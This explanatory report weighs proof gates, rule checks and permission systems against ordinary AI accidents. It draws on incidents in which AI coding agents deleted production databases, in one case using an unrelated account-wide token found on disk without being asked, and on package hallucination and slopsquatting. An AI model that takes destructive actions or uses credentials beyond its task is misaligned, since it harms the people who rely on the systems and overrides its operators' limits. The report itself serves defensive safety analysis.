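# Ordinary AI accidents as a case for requiring proofs before AI outputs are used

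## What a proof gate is and what counts as an accident

A proof gate is a checkpoint that lets an AI system's output (a program, a plan, a command to a machine) take effect only if a machine-checked proof shows that the output meets a specification. A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the output must or must not do. The AI system has to supply the proof along with the output, and a proof checker, which is a small program, accepts the proof only if every step is valid. The gate discards any output that lacks a valid proof. Where doing nothing would be dangerous, as in a moving car, a simple, verified fallback controller takes over.

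With a proof gate, nobody has to trust the AI system, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In 2025 a Linux patch series, *bpf*, proposed using proofs from solvers with more than 500,000 lines of code. Only the proof checker, which has about 5,000 lines, needs to be correct.

### From proof-carrying code to Guaranteed Safe AI

The idea is older than the AI systems researchers now apply it to. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) described how a kernel, the core of an operating system, could safely run a program from an untrusted source. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, and the program comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Necula and Lee called this proof-carrying code.

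A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* set out the method in detail. The party that will run the code writes a policy listing the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each. A mechanical procedure derives a logical formula, the verification condition, from the policy and the program text. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The party supplying the code has to find a proof of the formula, which can take a lot of work. The party running the code derives the formula again for itself and checks that the proof proves it. After that, the program can run any number of times with no further checks. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes validation fail, and if validation still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. Honest error was part of the motivation from the start. Necula contrasted the method with digital signatures, which only establish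 who produced a program, and noted that even trusted people "can make errors occasionally or even act maliciously".

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, applied the idea to AI. They argued that people can demand a safety proof for each action an AI system recommends, even if nobody understands how the system works inside, and that the proof's validity doesn't depend on the system's aims. Their main concern was hostile systems of greater than human ability, rather than accidents, and they wanted nuclear weapons and biological laboratories locked down first. They also wanted humans to stay in charge of the specification, and considered writing the code and the proof to be the hard parts. Which parts are hard has changed quickly. For *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed either. The researchers accepted the results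 because a proof assistant or a verified checker accepted them. A human still reviewed the specifications.

The fullest statement of the proposal is by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. (Dalrymple was at ARIA, the British research agency, which has funded a programme on the idea.) Their architecture has three parts:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
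- The **specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** supplies a certificate, open to audit, that the system or its output satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

Proof-carrying code had little need of a separate world model, since its policies concerned what happens inside a computer. A proof that a command to a power station will not black out a town needs a model of what the command causes outside the computer, and the guarantee is only as good as that model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, a proof covering a thousand steps guarantees only about a 37 percent chance of safety.

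Their verifier may also deliver something weaker than a proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. A proof gate is stricter and requires a proof. What it can cover depends heavily on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues think it feasible to specify a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials, but they see no easy way to formalise a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. The gate can let through any harmful behaviour that the specification or the world model fails to rule out. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), which attaches proofs to individual AI answers such as tax computations, explicitly excludes free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the specification itself from its scope.

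### A function that must not read past the end of a list

Suppose someone asks a coding model for a function that finds where a value *t* first occurs in a list *xs*, and gets this:

```
find(xs, t):
    i = 0
    while xs[i] != t:
        i = i + 1
    return i
```

Positions count from 0, so a list of three items has positions 0, 1 and 2. The specification deals with a single danger, reading outside the list:

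*For every list xs and every value t, whenever find reads xs[i], 0 ≤ i < length(xs).*

The programmer tries three tests. Searching [7, 8, 9] for 7 gives 0, searching it for 9 gives 2, and searching [5] for 5 gives 0. All three answers are correct, and no run reads outside the list. But every test looks for a value that is in the list. When asked to find 4 in [7, 8, 9], the function reads positions 0, 1 and 2, finds no match, and then tries to read position 3, which does not exist.

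Proving something about a loop normally requires an invariant, which is a statement that is true when the loop starts, stays true after every pass, and implies the property one wants. Here the invariant would have to imply that *i* is less than the length of the list. With an empty list, that property is false at the start because both are 0. With [7, 8, 9] and a search for 4, it is true for three reads and becomes false when *i* reaches 3. No invariant can work, because it would have to be true at *i* = 3 and imply a property that is false there. The specification is false for this program, so no valid proof exists. The gate therefore rejects the function, even though nobody thought to test a missing value.

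The repair is to change the loop condition to `i < length(xs) and xs[i] != t`. The function then reads `xs[i]` only if *i* is less than the list's length. Since *i* starts at 0 and never decreases, the proof that every read is in bounds takes only a couple of lines. The gate still guarantees only what the specification covers, so a function that ignored the list and always returned 0 would also pass. When the search fails, the repaired function returns 3, and a caller that uses 3 as a position repeats the original out-of-bounds read. The gate can catch that mistake only if the specification extends to the caller.

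Conventional software fails in this way at scale. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash of its customers' Windows machines on July 19, 2024 to a component that received 20 input values and tried to read a 21st. All twelve of the company's automated test cases had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the faulty read never happened in testing. A proof gate that required in-bounds reads for every possible input would have rejected the component. But a proof that assumed 21 inputs would have passed, and CrowdStrike's validation tool relied on the same assumption.

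### Proof gates and rule checks

As part of its remedy, CrowdStrike added a bounds check, which tests at the moment of reading whether the position lies inside the array. This took much less work than a proof would. A bounds check is a rule check, meaning a checkpoint that tests a single action against a fixed rule without proving anything about future behaviour. Another example is a permission that bars an AI agent from deleting a certain database.

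Under a rule check, the faulty `find` works until someone searches for a missing value, and then the check stops it at position 3. A proof gate keeps it from running at all. How much this difference matters depends on the harm done by stopping partway. A web page can show an error message, but a controller in flight needs something else that can take over.

Run-time checks and proofs sometimes give the same safety at different speeds. Necula compared proof-carrying code with an existing system for packet filters, small programs that pick out network traffic inside the kernel. The existing system tested every memory access as the filter ran. Necula enforced the same policy with a proof checked once beforehand, which allowed hand-tuned machine code in place of an interpreted language, and the filters ran ten times faster. Necula also pointed out that the methods combine well, since inserting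 a bounds check into a program makes the proof easy, as it did for `find`.

The difference between a rule check and a proof is larger for sequences of actions. A rule check may approve each of five steps in an agent's plan because each is within the agent's permissions, even though together they destroy something valuable. A proof about the whole plan could rule that out if the specification covers that loss and the world model describes how the steps cause it.

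### Soundness and the trusted base

A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that violates the specification. *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof*, by Sun and Su, discusses soundness alongside completeness, which means always proving the property when it holds. No automatic verifier can have both for programs in general, so a sound one will reject some outputs that satisfy the specification.

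The Linux kernel does this daily. It lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, after a built-in verifier has checked them for safety. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two blocks of data, one after the other, into a buffer of 800 bytes. The first block takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800, and the second takes up at most the remaining 800 − *u*, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest. But the verifier tracks the second block's starting point and length separately, each as a range from 0 to 800. It adds the two ranges and concludes that the write might reach byte 1,600.

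A proof can still get the program loaded. The kernel expresses the possible error as a formula, which is true only if execution reaches this point and the write overruns the buffer. A solver outside the kernel then proves that the formula is contradictory. In this case the proof takes 33 steps and relies mainly on the fact that *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. A checker inside the kernel examines the steps, and the program loads if they are valid.

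Everything then depends on the checker, and the existing one was not sound. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it, including invalid rules of algebra and proof steps it accepted without examining. They forged certificates that would get unsafe programs past a safety check. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof of soundness.

Even so, users must take a good deal on trust. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean anything: the specification, the world model, the checker and the hardware. Cai and colleagues' list includes the part of the kernel that writes the formula, their description of computer arithmetic and the C compiler. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a verified boundary around an AI agent. Its trusted base includes the boundary policy, the verification software and the assumption that every effect the agent has on the outside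 passes through the modelled interface. The trusted base excludes the AI model, its prompts and its training.

### Accidents, misuse and systems with aims of their own

An accident is harm from an error that nobody intended and that was not selected for its ability to pass the checks. This excludes deliberate misuse, where a person wants the harm, and harm from an AI system that pursues its own aims against its developers' wishes. Both can involve an adversary, meaning a person or system that searches for harmful outputs that pass the checks.

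*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, makes nearly the same distinctions but uses the terms mistakes, misuse and misalignment. It adds structural risks, where many parties interact and no single one is at fault. In its example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. Much smaller errors can also add up to an accident. When every step of a long task can fail and later steps build on earlier ones, the chance of success falls as the task gets longer, which is called compounding error.

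Some errors lie between accident and attack. Shah and colleagues imagine a stock-trading system whose training rewards profit and penalises insider trading only when someone catches it. The system may come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate. This resembles an accident because nobody set out to produce a fraud, but training has favoured whatever escaped detection, so the error has in effect been selected for passing checks. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, draws the boundary differently and groups reliability problems and possible loss of control together as malfunctions.

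This report examines the thesis that proof gates work best against ordinary error, which is common, unwanted by everyone involved, and not designed to exploit gaps in the specification. If so, the gates should prove useful against everyday mistakes before anyone has to rely on them against an adversary.

Shah and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They hold that when there is no adversary, standard safety engineering such as testing can drastically reduce the risk of mistakes, which is largely why they leave mistakes out of their strategy. They do, however, list "shields" that verify the safety of AI actions among four remedies for mistakes. They were also writing about harm on the scale of humanity, and a deleted database or a fleet of crashed computers is far smaller than that.

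## Agents that deleted production systems: PocketOS and Amazon

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers relied on, in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool then made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud provider Railway hosted the database.

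### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers try out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. This is a problem with the login details one part of the system uses to reach another. Without being asked to delete anything, the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, roughly a virtual disk.

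To delete a volume on Railway, a program needs an API token, a string of characters that works like a password. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it also gave full authority over the rest of the account, including the power to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request with the token and the volume's ID. Railway's system immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database, without a confirmation step.

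The backups Crane relied on disappeared too, because Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume. The most recent surviving copy he could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent Saturday helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, people were arriving to pick up cars, and the firms had no record of who they were.

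When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also quoted an instruction not to run destructive commands without an explicit request. A model's after-the-fact explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. But Railway confirmed, in its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume.

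Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over everything. Abdelwahab said that some tokens were limited to a single project or environment, but that PocketOS's covered the whole account. He conceded that the token creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". He also said there had been no chance to undo the deletion because the agent had used an older route, a direct request from a program, which had no delay. When someone deleted a volume from Railway's web dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before destroying the data.

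Railway recovered the data. It keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the user interface. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. It puts the recovery on Sunday, while *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) has Crane confirming it on Monday. The harm was a weekend of disruption and emergency work, not the loss of three months of records that Crane had feared. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to requests from programs as well.

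### Amazon's two disputes

Amazon's accidents are harder to reconstruct because the company and the press disagree about them. In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, was down for 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee described this outage and a second one as "small but entirely foreseeable".

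Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the outage had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise, and that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also denied that the second outage had affected AWS, and told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

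These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon disputes who was at fault, but not that Kiro deleted the environment. Its explanation resembles what happened at PocketOS, where the agent also had credentials with more authority than the job needed. Amazon's remedy was to require peer review for production access, which is a rule check done by a person.

A proof gate could easily have let Kiro's plan through. Deleting an environment and rebuilding it is a normal way to repair it, and the plan might well have satisfied a specification that described only the end result, an environment that exists and has the right settings. To rule the plan out, someone would have had to add that the service must stay available during the repair. Anyone who thought of that could also have taken the much simpler step of requiring a colleague's approval before an agent deletes a production environment.

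On March 2, 2026, customers on Amazon's retail site saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. It lost another 6.3 million orders in an outage on March 5. NDTV took these figures from a Business Insider report on internal documents. According to the documents, Amazon's AI assistant Q helped trigger the first outage. The second followed a change that someone had put into production without following the formal documentation and approval process.

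Amazon again objected to the coverage, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its own systems then let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have. AI may have played a larger part. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and someone removed the reference before the meeting.

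Even on Amazon's account, a proof gate on the AI tool's actions would not have prevented the wiki incident, because the tool only advised an engineer, who then acted on the advice. A gate on every change to production, whoever makes it, might have caught the engineer's mistake. But if somebody had built the world model from the same outdated wiki, the bad change could have had a valid proof. A gate also can't stop a change that bypasses it, as the March 5 change bypassed the approval process.

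Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of its most important retail systems (Canadian Occupational Safety, *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*). Engineers need extra approvals, and their changes must pass automated reliability checks. Amazon denies introducing approval requirements specifically for work done with AI.

### A rule that would have stopped the deletion

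For PocketOS, a sufficient rule fits in one sentence: an agent may delete production data only if a person has approved that deletion and a recent backup exists somewhere the deletion cannot reach. Railway's servers could apply it to every request to delete a volume *v*:

```
allow delete(v) only if
    v is not in production
    or (a person has approved deleting v
        and a backup of v, less than 24 hours old,
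            exists where deleting v cannot affect it)
```

The PocketOS request fails this test wherever the backups were stored, because the volume was in production and nobody had approved its deletion. A rule check is enough to apply the test, since the server only has to look up three facts about one request: which environment the volume belongs to, whether an approval is on file, and where the latest backup is.

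Where the check sits matters more. PocketOS already had safety rules in its project settings, and Cursor had its own, but these were instructions in a prompt, which influence what a model does without enforcing anything. A check on the tools that Cursor offers the agent could also have failed if the agent could still use a token from the disk to send a request straight to Railway. The reliable place for the check is Railway's end, since every request has to arrive there. Railway also has to look up the environment in its own records, because the agent had apparently mistaken the volume for a staging one.

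A newer model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar mistake three months later, in July 2026. It mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). This time the backups restored only part of the data. Antipov called it a lesson in the harm unlimited permissions can do. The rule above would have stopped this deletion too, if it had covered databases as well as volumes and the database's host had applied it.

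That proviso matters because a rule about one command doesn't restrict the others. Some time after Railway extended its 48-hour delay, a customer posting as docrocket-mad reported losing a business's bookings, customer data and financial records, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A command run inside the database had removed a whole group of tables. The customer didn't say whether an AI agent had run it. The command left the volume intact, so the delay on deleting volumes did not apply. The customer had read Railway's post about PocketOS and expected the disaster backups to help, but was told in the forum that they did not cover commands run inside a database.

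### What a proof adds to a permission

Suppose Railway had adopted the rule above. An agent gets a person's approval and deletes a production volume that has a backup elsewhere. A minute later, it deletes the backup. The rule covers only volumes, so it allows the second deletion too, and the data is lost.

PocketOS needs an invariant, like the one for the `find` loop, that at least one copy of the data exists at all times. Proving this for every possible sequence of requests comes down to two smaller tasks. The first is to show that a copy exists at the start. The second is to show, for each type of request the system accepts, that if a copy exists beforehand and the rule allows the request, a copy still exists afterwards. If both hold, no sequence of allowed requests, however long, can destroy the last copy.

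Someone attempting this proof for the rule above would get stuck at "delete backup" and would see what to change. The rule should cover every kind of deletion and refuse any request that would remove the last copy. The proof can be completed with this new rule. After that, the server only has to check requests one at a time, and the agent never has to supply a proof. The protection still depends on the list of request types being complete. If the list omits commands run inside the database, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't prevent an agent from using those commands to delete a customer's tables.

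The same method would have exposed the fault at Railway, because an attempt to prove that no request destroys a volume within 48 hours would have failed at the older route. But Railway already knew about the fault without a proof. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer who had deleted the wrong production volume through the same route asked for help in Railway's forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the route "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately", and quoted the company's documentation to that effect.

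Proofs are more useful when permissions become too numerous for anyone to keep track of. Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing permissions, is designed with this in mind. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids a type of request, by setting out who can do what, to which resource and under what conditions. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, a request succeeds only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. Since March 2026 AWS customers have been able to apply Cedar policies to AI agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway outside the agent's code intercepts its requests to use tools and checks each one against the policies. In Cedar, the PocketOS rule might look like this:

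```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"deleteVolume", resource)
when   { resource.environment == "production" }
unless { context.approvedByPerson && context.backupElsewhere };
```

A policy that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. So even if another policy let the holder of an account-wide token do anything, this one would still block the deletion.

Applying the policy to a request is an ordinary rule check, and the proofs are done beforehand. *Cedar* (2024) describes how the language's designers modelled it in Lean, a system for writing and checking proofs, and proved important properties of its design. They also made it possible to analyse a company's own policies. Software translates two sets of policies into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a request that one set allows and the other doesn't. If the solver shows that no such request exists, the two sets allow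 exactly the same requests.

A company could use this to find out whether its existing policies already prevent unapproved deletions in production. It would compare those policies with the same policies plus the one above. If the two sets are equivalent, the existing policies already prevent these deletions. If they differ, the solver can produce an example of a deletion that currently gets through, such as one using a credential meant for managing web domains.

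The example policy also has a flaw that a programmer could easily overlook. Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. If a request arrives with the approval field missing, instead of set to "false", the example policy causes an error, Cedar skips it, and a broad permission elsewhere lets the deletion through. Cedar's validator can catch such mistakes before anyone uses the policy, if the company has declared which fields may be missing.

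Even a flawless analysis covers only the decision to allow or refuse. It can't establish that a person gave the approval or that the backup works. It also applies only to requests that pass through the gateway. PocketOS's agent used a token it found on disk to contact Railway directly. A gateway around its usual tools would not have intercepted that request.

### Which accidents a rule could have prevented

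The PocketOS and Amazon incidents made the news, so they may not be typical. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data security company Cyera, covers a wider set. It draws on 7,246 publicly reported AI incident records from September 2023 to May 2026, gathered from incident databases, research, the security press and community forums. Halamish and Tokarev sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system did harm without an outside attacker, which makes them accidents or close to it.

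The table gives Cyera's count for each type of incident. The last column, which is not from Cyera, gives a judgment on whether someone could have written a suitable rule in advance.

| Type of incident | Count | Could someone have written a rule in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of data or code | 65 | Yes: no deletion without approval and a separate backup |
| Poor access control, bypassed guardrails | 59 | Mostly: give the agent only the permissions its task needs |
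| Service and physical disruption | 30 | Partly: review changes to production, but no short rule keeps a robotaxi out of trouble |
| Silent corruption of data or results | 23 | Rarely: the rule would have to define a correct result |
| Exposure of data or secrets | 22 | Partly: block passwords and keys, but a summary sent to the wrong person is harder to recognise |
| Financial loss | 19 | Mostly: set a limit on spending or losses |

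The counts add up to 218, 30 more than the 188 cases. Some incidents may belong to more than one type, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Elsewhere they give the number of data exposures as 18. The totals are best read as rough proportions. Deletion, poor access control and financial loss, the easiest types to write rules for, make up 143 of the 218 entries, about two thirds.

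The individual cases mostly support this. One coding agent got stuck retrying a task and ran up a $4,200 bill in three hours. A spending cap would have stopped it sooner, and AWS has since added limits on how fast agents can use paid services, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. Another user asked an agent to close one cryptocurrency position, and the agent moved nearly the whole balance into a different account. A rule could have restricted it to that position. The case of an autonomous trading agent that lost 62 percent of its capital in 17 days is more mixed. A rule could have stopped the agent after it lost the first 10 percent, but could not have ensured that it chose good trades.

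These numbers are only a rough guide, partly because Cyera sells protection against the problem it is counting. Obvious accidents, such as a deleted database, are also more likely to be reported publicly. Halamish and Tokarev themselves expect that companies rarely disclose leaked secrets or excessive permissions. Silent corruption is probably undercounted too, since the people affected may never notice it. If so, the real share of accidents that a simple rule could have prevented may be lower than two thirds.

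Some of the details are doubtful too. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, but Railway says it restored everything. They also list three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of exactly $47,000, which could be a coincidence or one story that spread in several versions. The number of cases rose steeply from December 2025, after only 27 in the first eleven months of that year. Either wider use of agents or greater public interest in their failures would explain the rise. Calculating an accident rate from the study would require a count of the agents that worked without incident over the same period, which nobody has.

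### Would permissions and backups have been enough?

Ordinary safeguards would have prevented or reversed most of the damage described here. At PocketOS, either a token limited to managing domains or a confirmation step that the agent could not complete by itself would have prevented the deletion. The 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse, and an off-site backup eventually did reverse it. Crane's own demands are confirmations, narrower tokens, separate backups, published recovery times and enforcement outside the prompt, none of which requires a proof.

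The best reply is that many of these safeguards already existed. Railway offered narrower tokens and had the delay on its dashboard. Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon's retail business had an approval process on March 5. In each case the safeguard could be bypassed. Trying to prove that a safeguard can't be bypassed is a good way to find such gaps, because a proof has to cover every case.

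That is a good argument for verifying permission systems, but it gives little support to proof gates. With Cedar, people prove properties of a set of policies when the policies change, and the agent supplies no proof. A full proof gate would require a proof with each output, along with a specification and world model detailed enough to support it. Such a gate also wouldn't help organisations that neglect basic security, because a team that leaves an account-wide token in a file is unlikely to write a formal specification of its infrastructure.

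Permissions and backups have drawbacks. If an agent must ask before every risky step, it saves less work, and people who see too many requests may start approving them without reading. Delaying deletions avoids some of this, because the agent can keep working and a person can still undo the damage. But a backup can't undo a password leak, and PocketOS's backup didn't help the people at rental counters on Saturday morning.

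The objection also concerns accidents in which an agent did something it should never have had the power to do. How much these simple safeguards should lower the priority of provable safety depends on other kinds of accidents too, including long tasks in which small permitted errors add up. In many of Cyera's cases of silent corruption, limiting permissions would not have prevented the damage, because the agent needed access to the records to do its job. Backups don't help much in those cases either, since each new one copies the errors until somebody notices them.

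## Generated code that runs but is wrong

A coding model can also stay within its permissions and write a program that is wrong. How useful a proof gate would be there depends on the kind of error, since cheaper tools already catch some kinds. The `find` function from earlier, which should return the first position of a value in a list, can go wrong in each of these ways:

| Kind of error | What it would look like in `find` | What catches it |
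|---|---|---|
| Invented name | It calls a function, or installs a package, that does not exist | A compiler, or a lookup in the package index |
| Crash or memory error | It reads past the end of the list | A proof against a general specification that suits any program, such as "every read is in bounds" |
| Wrong behaviour | It always returns 0 | A proof against a specification written for `find` |

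Testing can expose all of these errors, but only on inputs that somebody tries. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, normally rejects undefined names. Python checks little in advance, so an invented function can go unnoticed until the program reaches the line that calls it.

### Packages that do not exist

Programmers usually use packages, which are ready-made bundles of code that they install from public indexes such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, an error researchers call package hallucination.

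Joseph Spracklen and colleagues published the best-known study of invented package names in 2025. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes the study's design. Spracklen's team took about 40,000 programming questions, half from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and half written by a language model. The team used the questions to generate 576,000 code samples with 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024, then checked the package names in the code against lists of real packages. On average, commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the packages they named, and open-source models invented 21.7 percent. The team collected 205,474 different invented names.

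Churilov put the same questions to five newer models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In the latest version of the study, from November 2026, between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of package mentions were invented, depending on the model, and between 2.2 and 3.4 percent of answers contained at least one invented package. The best commercial model of 2024 invented 3.59 percent, so commercial models had barely improved. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with open weights, did about as well as the others. Small models still do far worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of 24.7 percent for Python across eight models, and one model with about 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half the packages it named. Giving the models relevant material to consult first cut the average to 11.5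 percent.

Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some correct package references as inventions because a package's name in code can differ from the name used to install it. For example, the image library scikit-image is installed under that name but appears in code as `skimage`. Correcting this and checking every name against the live indexes lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. The models answered each question only once and could not try installing the packages. A coding agent that runs its own code would see the installation fail and could correct the mistake, so finished programs probably contain fewer invented packages than these figures suggest.

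A proof gate has nothing to add here. To establish that a package exists, a program only has to look it up.

### When somebody registers the invented name

If nobody has published a package under the invented name, the installation fails and the developer loses a few minutes. But anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither index reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask popular models thousands of programming questions, collect the package names that don't exist, and publish malicious packages under them. If a developer later asks a similar question and the model produces one of those names, the installer fetches and runs the attacker's code. Churilov estimates that collecting the names would cost about $1,160 in model fees. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python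 Software Foundation with naming this practice slopsquatting.

When a model mistakenly names a package that doesn't exist, looking up the name exposes the error. Once an attacker registers that name, the model can make the same mistake and the lookup will confirm that the package exists.

Churilov found that someone registered about 1 percent of the invented names within six months. A list of the names had accidentally been public during that time, which made it possible to test whether publicity speeds up registration. Names on the list were no more likely to be registered than unpublished names, though an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points remains possible. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the indexes had removed. After the experiment, someone registered a package containing malware under one of the invented names. Churilov's figures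 don't show how many developers installed any of these packages.

A lookup also misses packages that exist but aren't what the developer needs. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) ran coding models on local machines and used a classifier to judge the packages they recommended. The classifier flagged 179 of 823 recommendations. About half of the flagged names were already on PyPI, so a simple lookup would have passed them. Many of these were probably harmless. The most frequent was `pil`, which is easily confused with the image library Pillow, and another was a package belonging to Mozilla.

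A company can guard against both the accident and the attack by installing only packages on an approved list. This rule check works until someone approves a bad package. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way to check package names while the model is still writing them. This avoids a failed installation, but if the check uses the whole public index as its list, a name that an attacker has registered will still pass. Proof-carrying code could in principle do better because its policy covers what a package does rather than its name, but someone would have to supply a proof for every package in use.

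### Proving that 123 libraries do not crash

Requiring proofs before code is used works much better for crashes and memory errors. The rule that a program must not read outside its own memory doesn't depend on what the program is for, so a single specification can serve for thousands of programs.

The largest demonstration so far is a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are all part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library.

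A fuzz test already contains most of a specification, because its writer has chosen which part of the library to run and what counts as a failure. Anthropic and Theorem kept those choices but required the test to pass for every input under 64 MB, not only the inputs tried. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the resulting property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude proved this for 239 entry points. Assertions are checks that programmers write into the code, so some of the proofs may also cover behaviour particular to one library.

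No amount of fuzzing could establish the same thing. There are 2⁸⁰ possible ten-byte inputs, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 38 billion years.

Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant whose small kernel checked them. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) ("Anthropic is developing a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI"). The OpenNET article puts a typical program at 18,000 machine instructions, with 600,000 lines of proof.

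A library with a bug that could make it crash had no valid proof, so Claude had to repair the code before it could finish. OpenNET reports that it found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of a buffer. The proofs for repaired libraries cover only the repaired code, so they don't protect anyone still running the old versions.

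The guarantee also covers only single-threaded programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. It does not cover parts of a library that no fuzz test reaches. Anthropic also published specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so the 239 entry points are the successes from a longer list. PCs and servers mostly use x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V. But eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program under Linux.

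Proving properties of the compiled code means the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Another project shows why this matters. Ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved it correct. *Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing the result revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on and that the proof assumed was correct.

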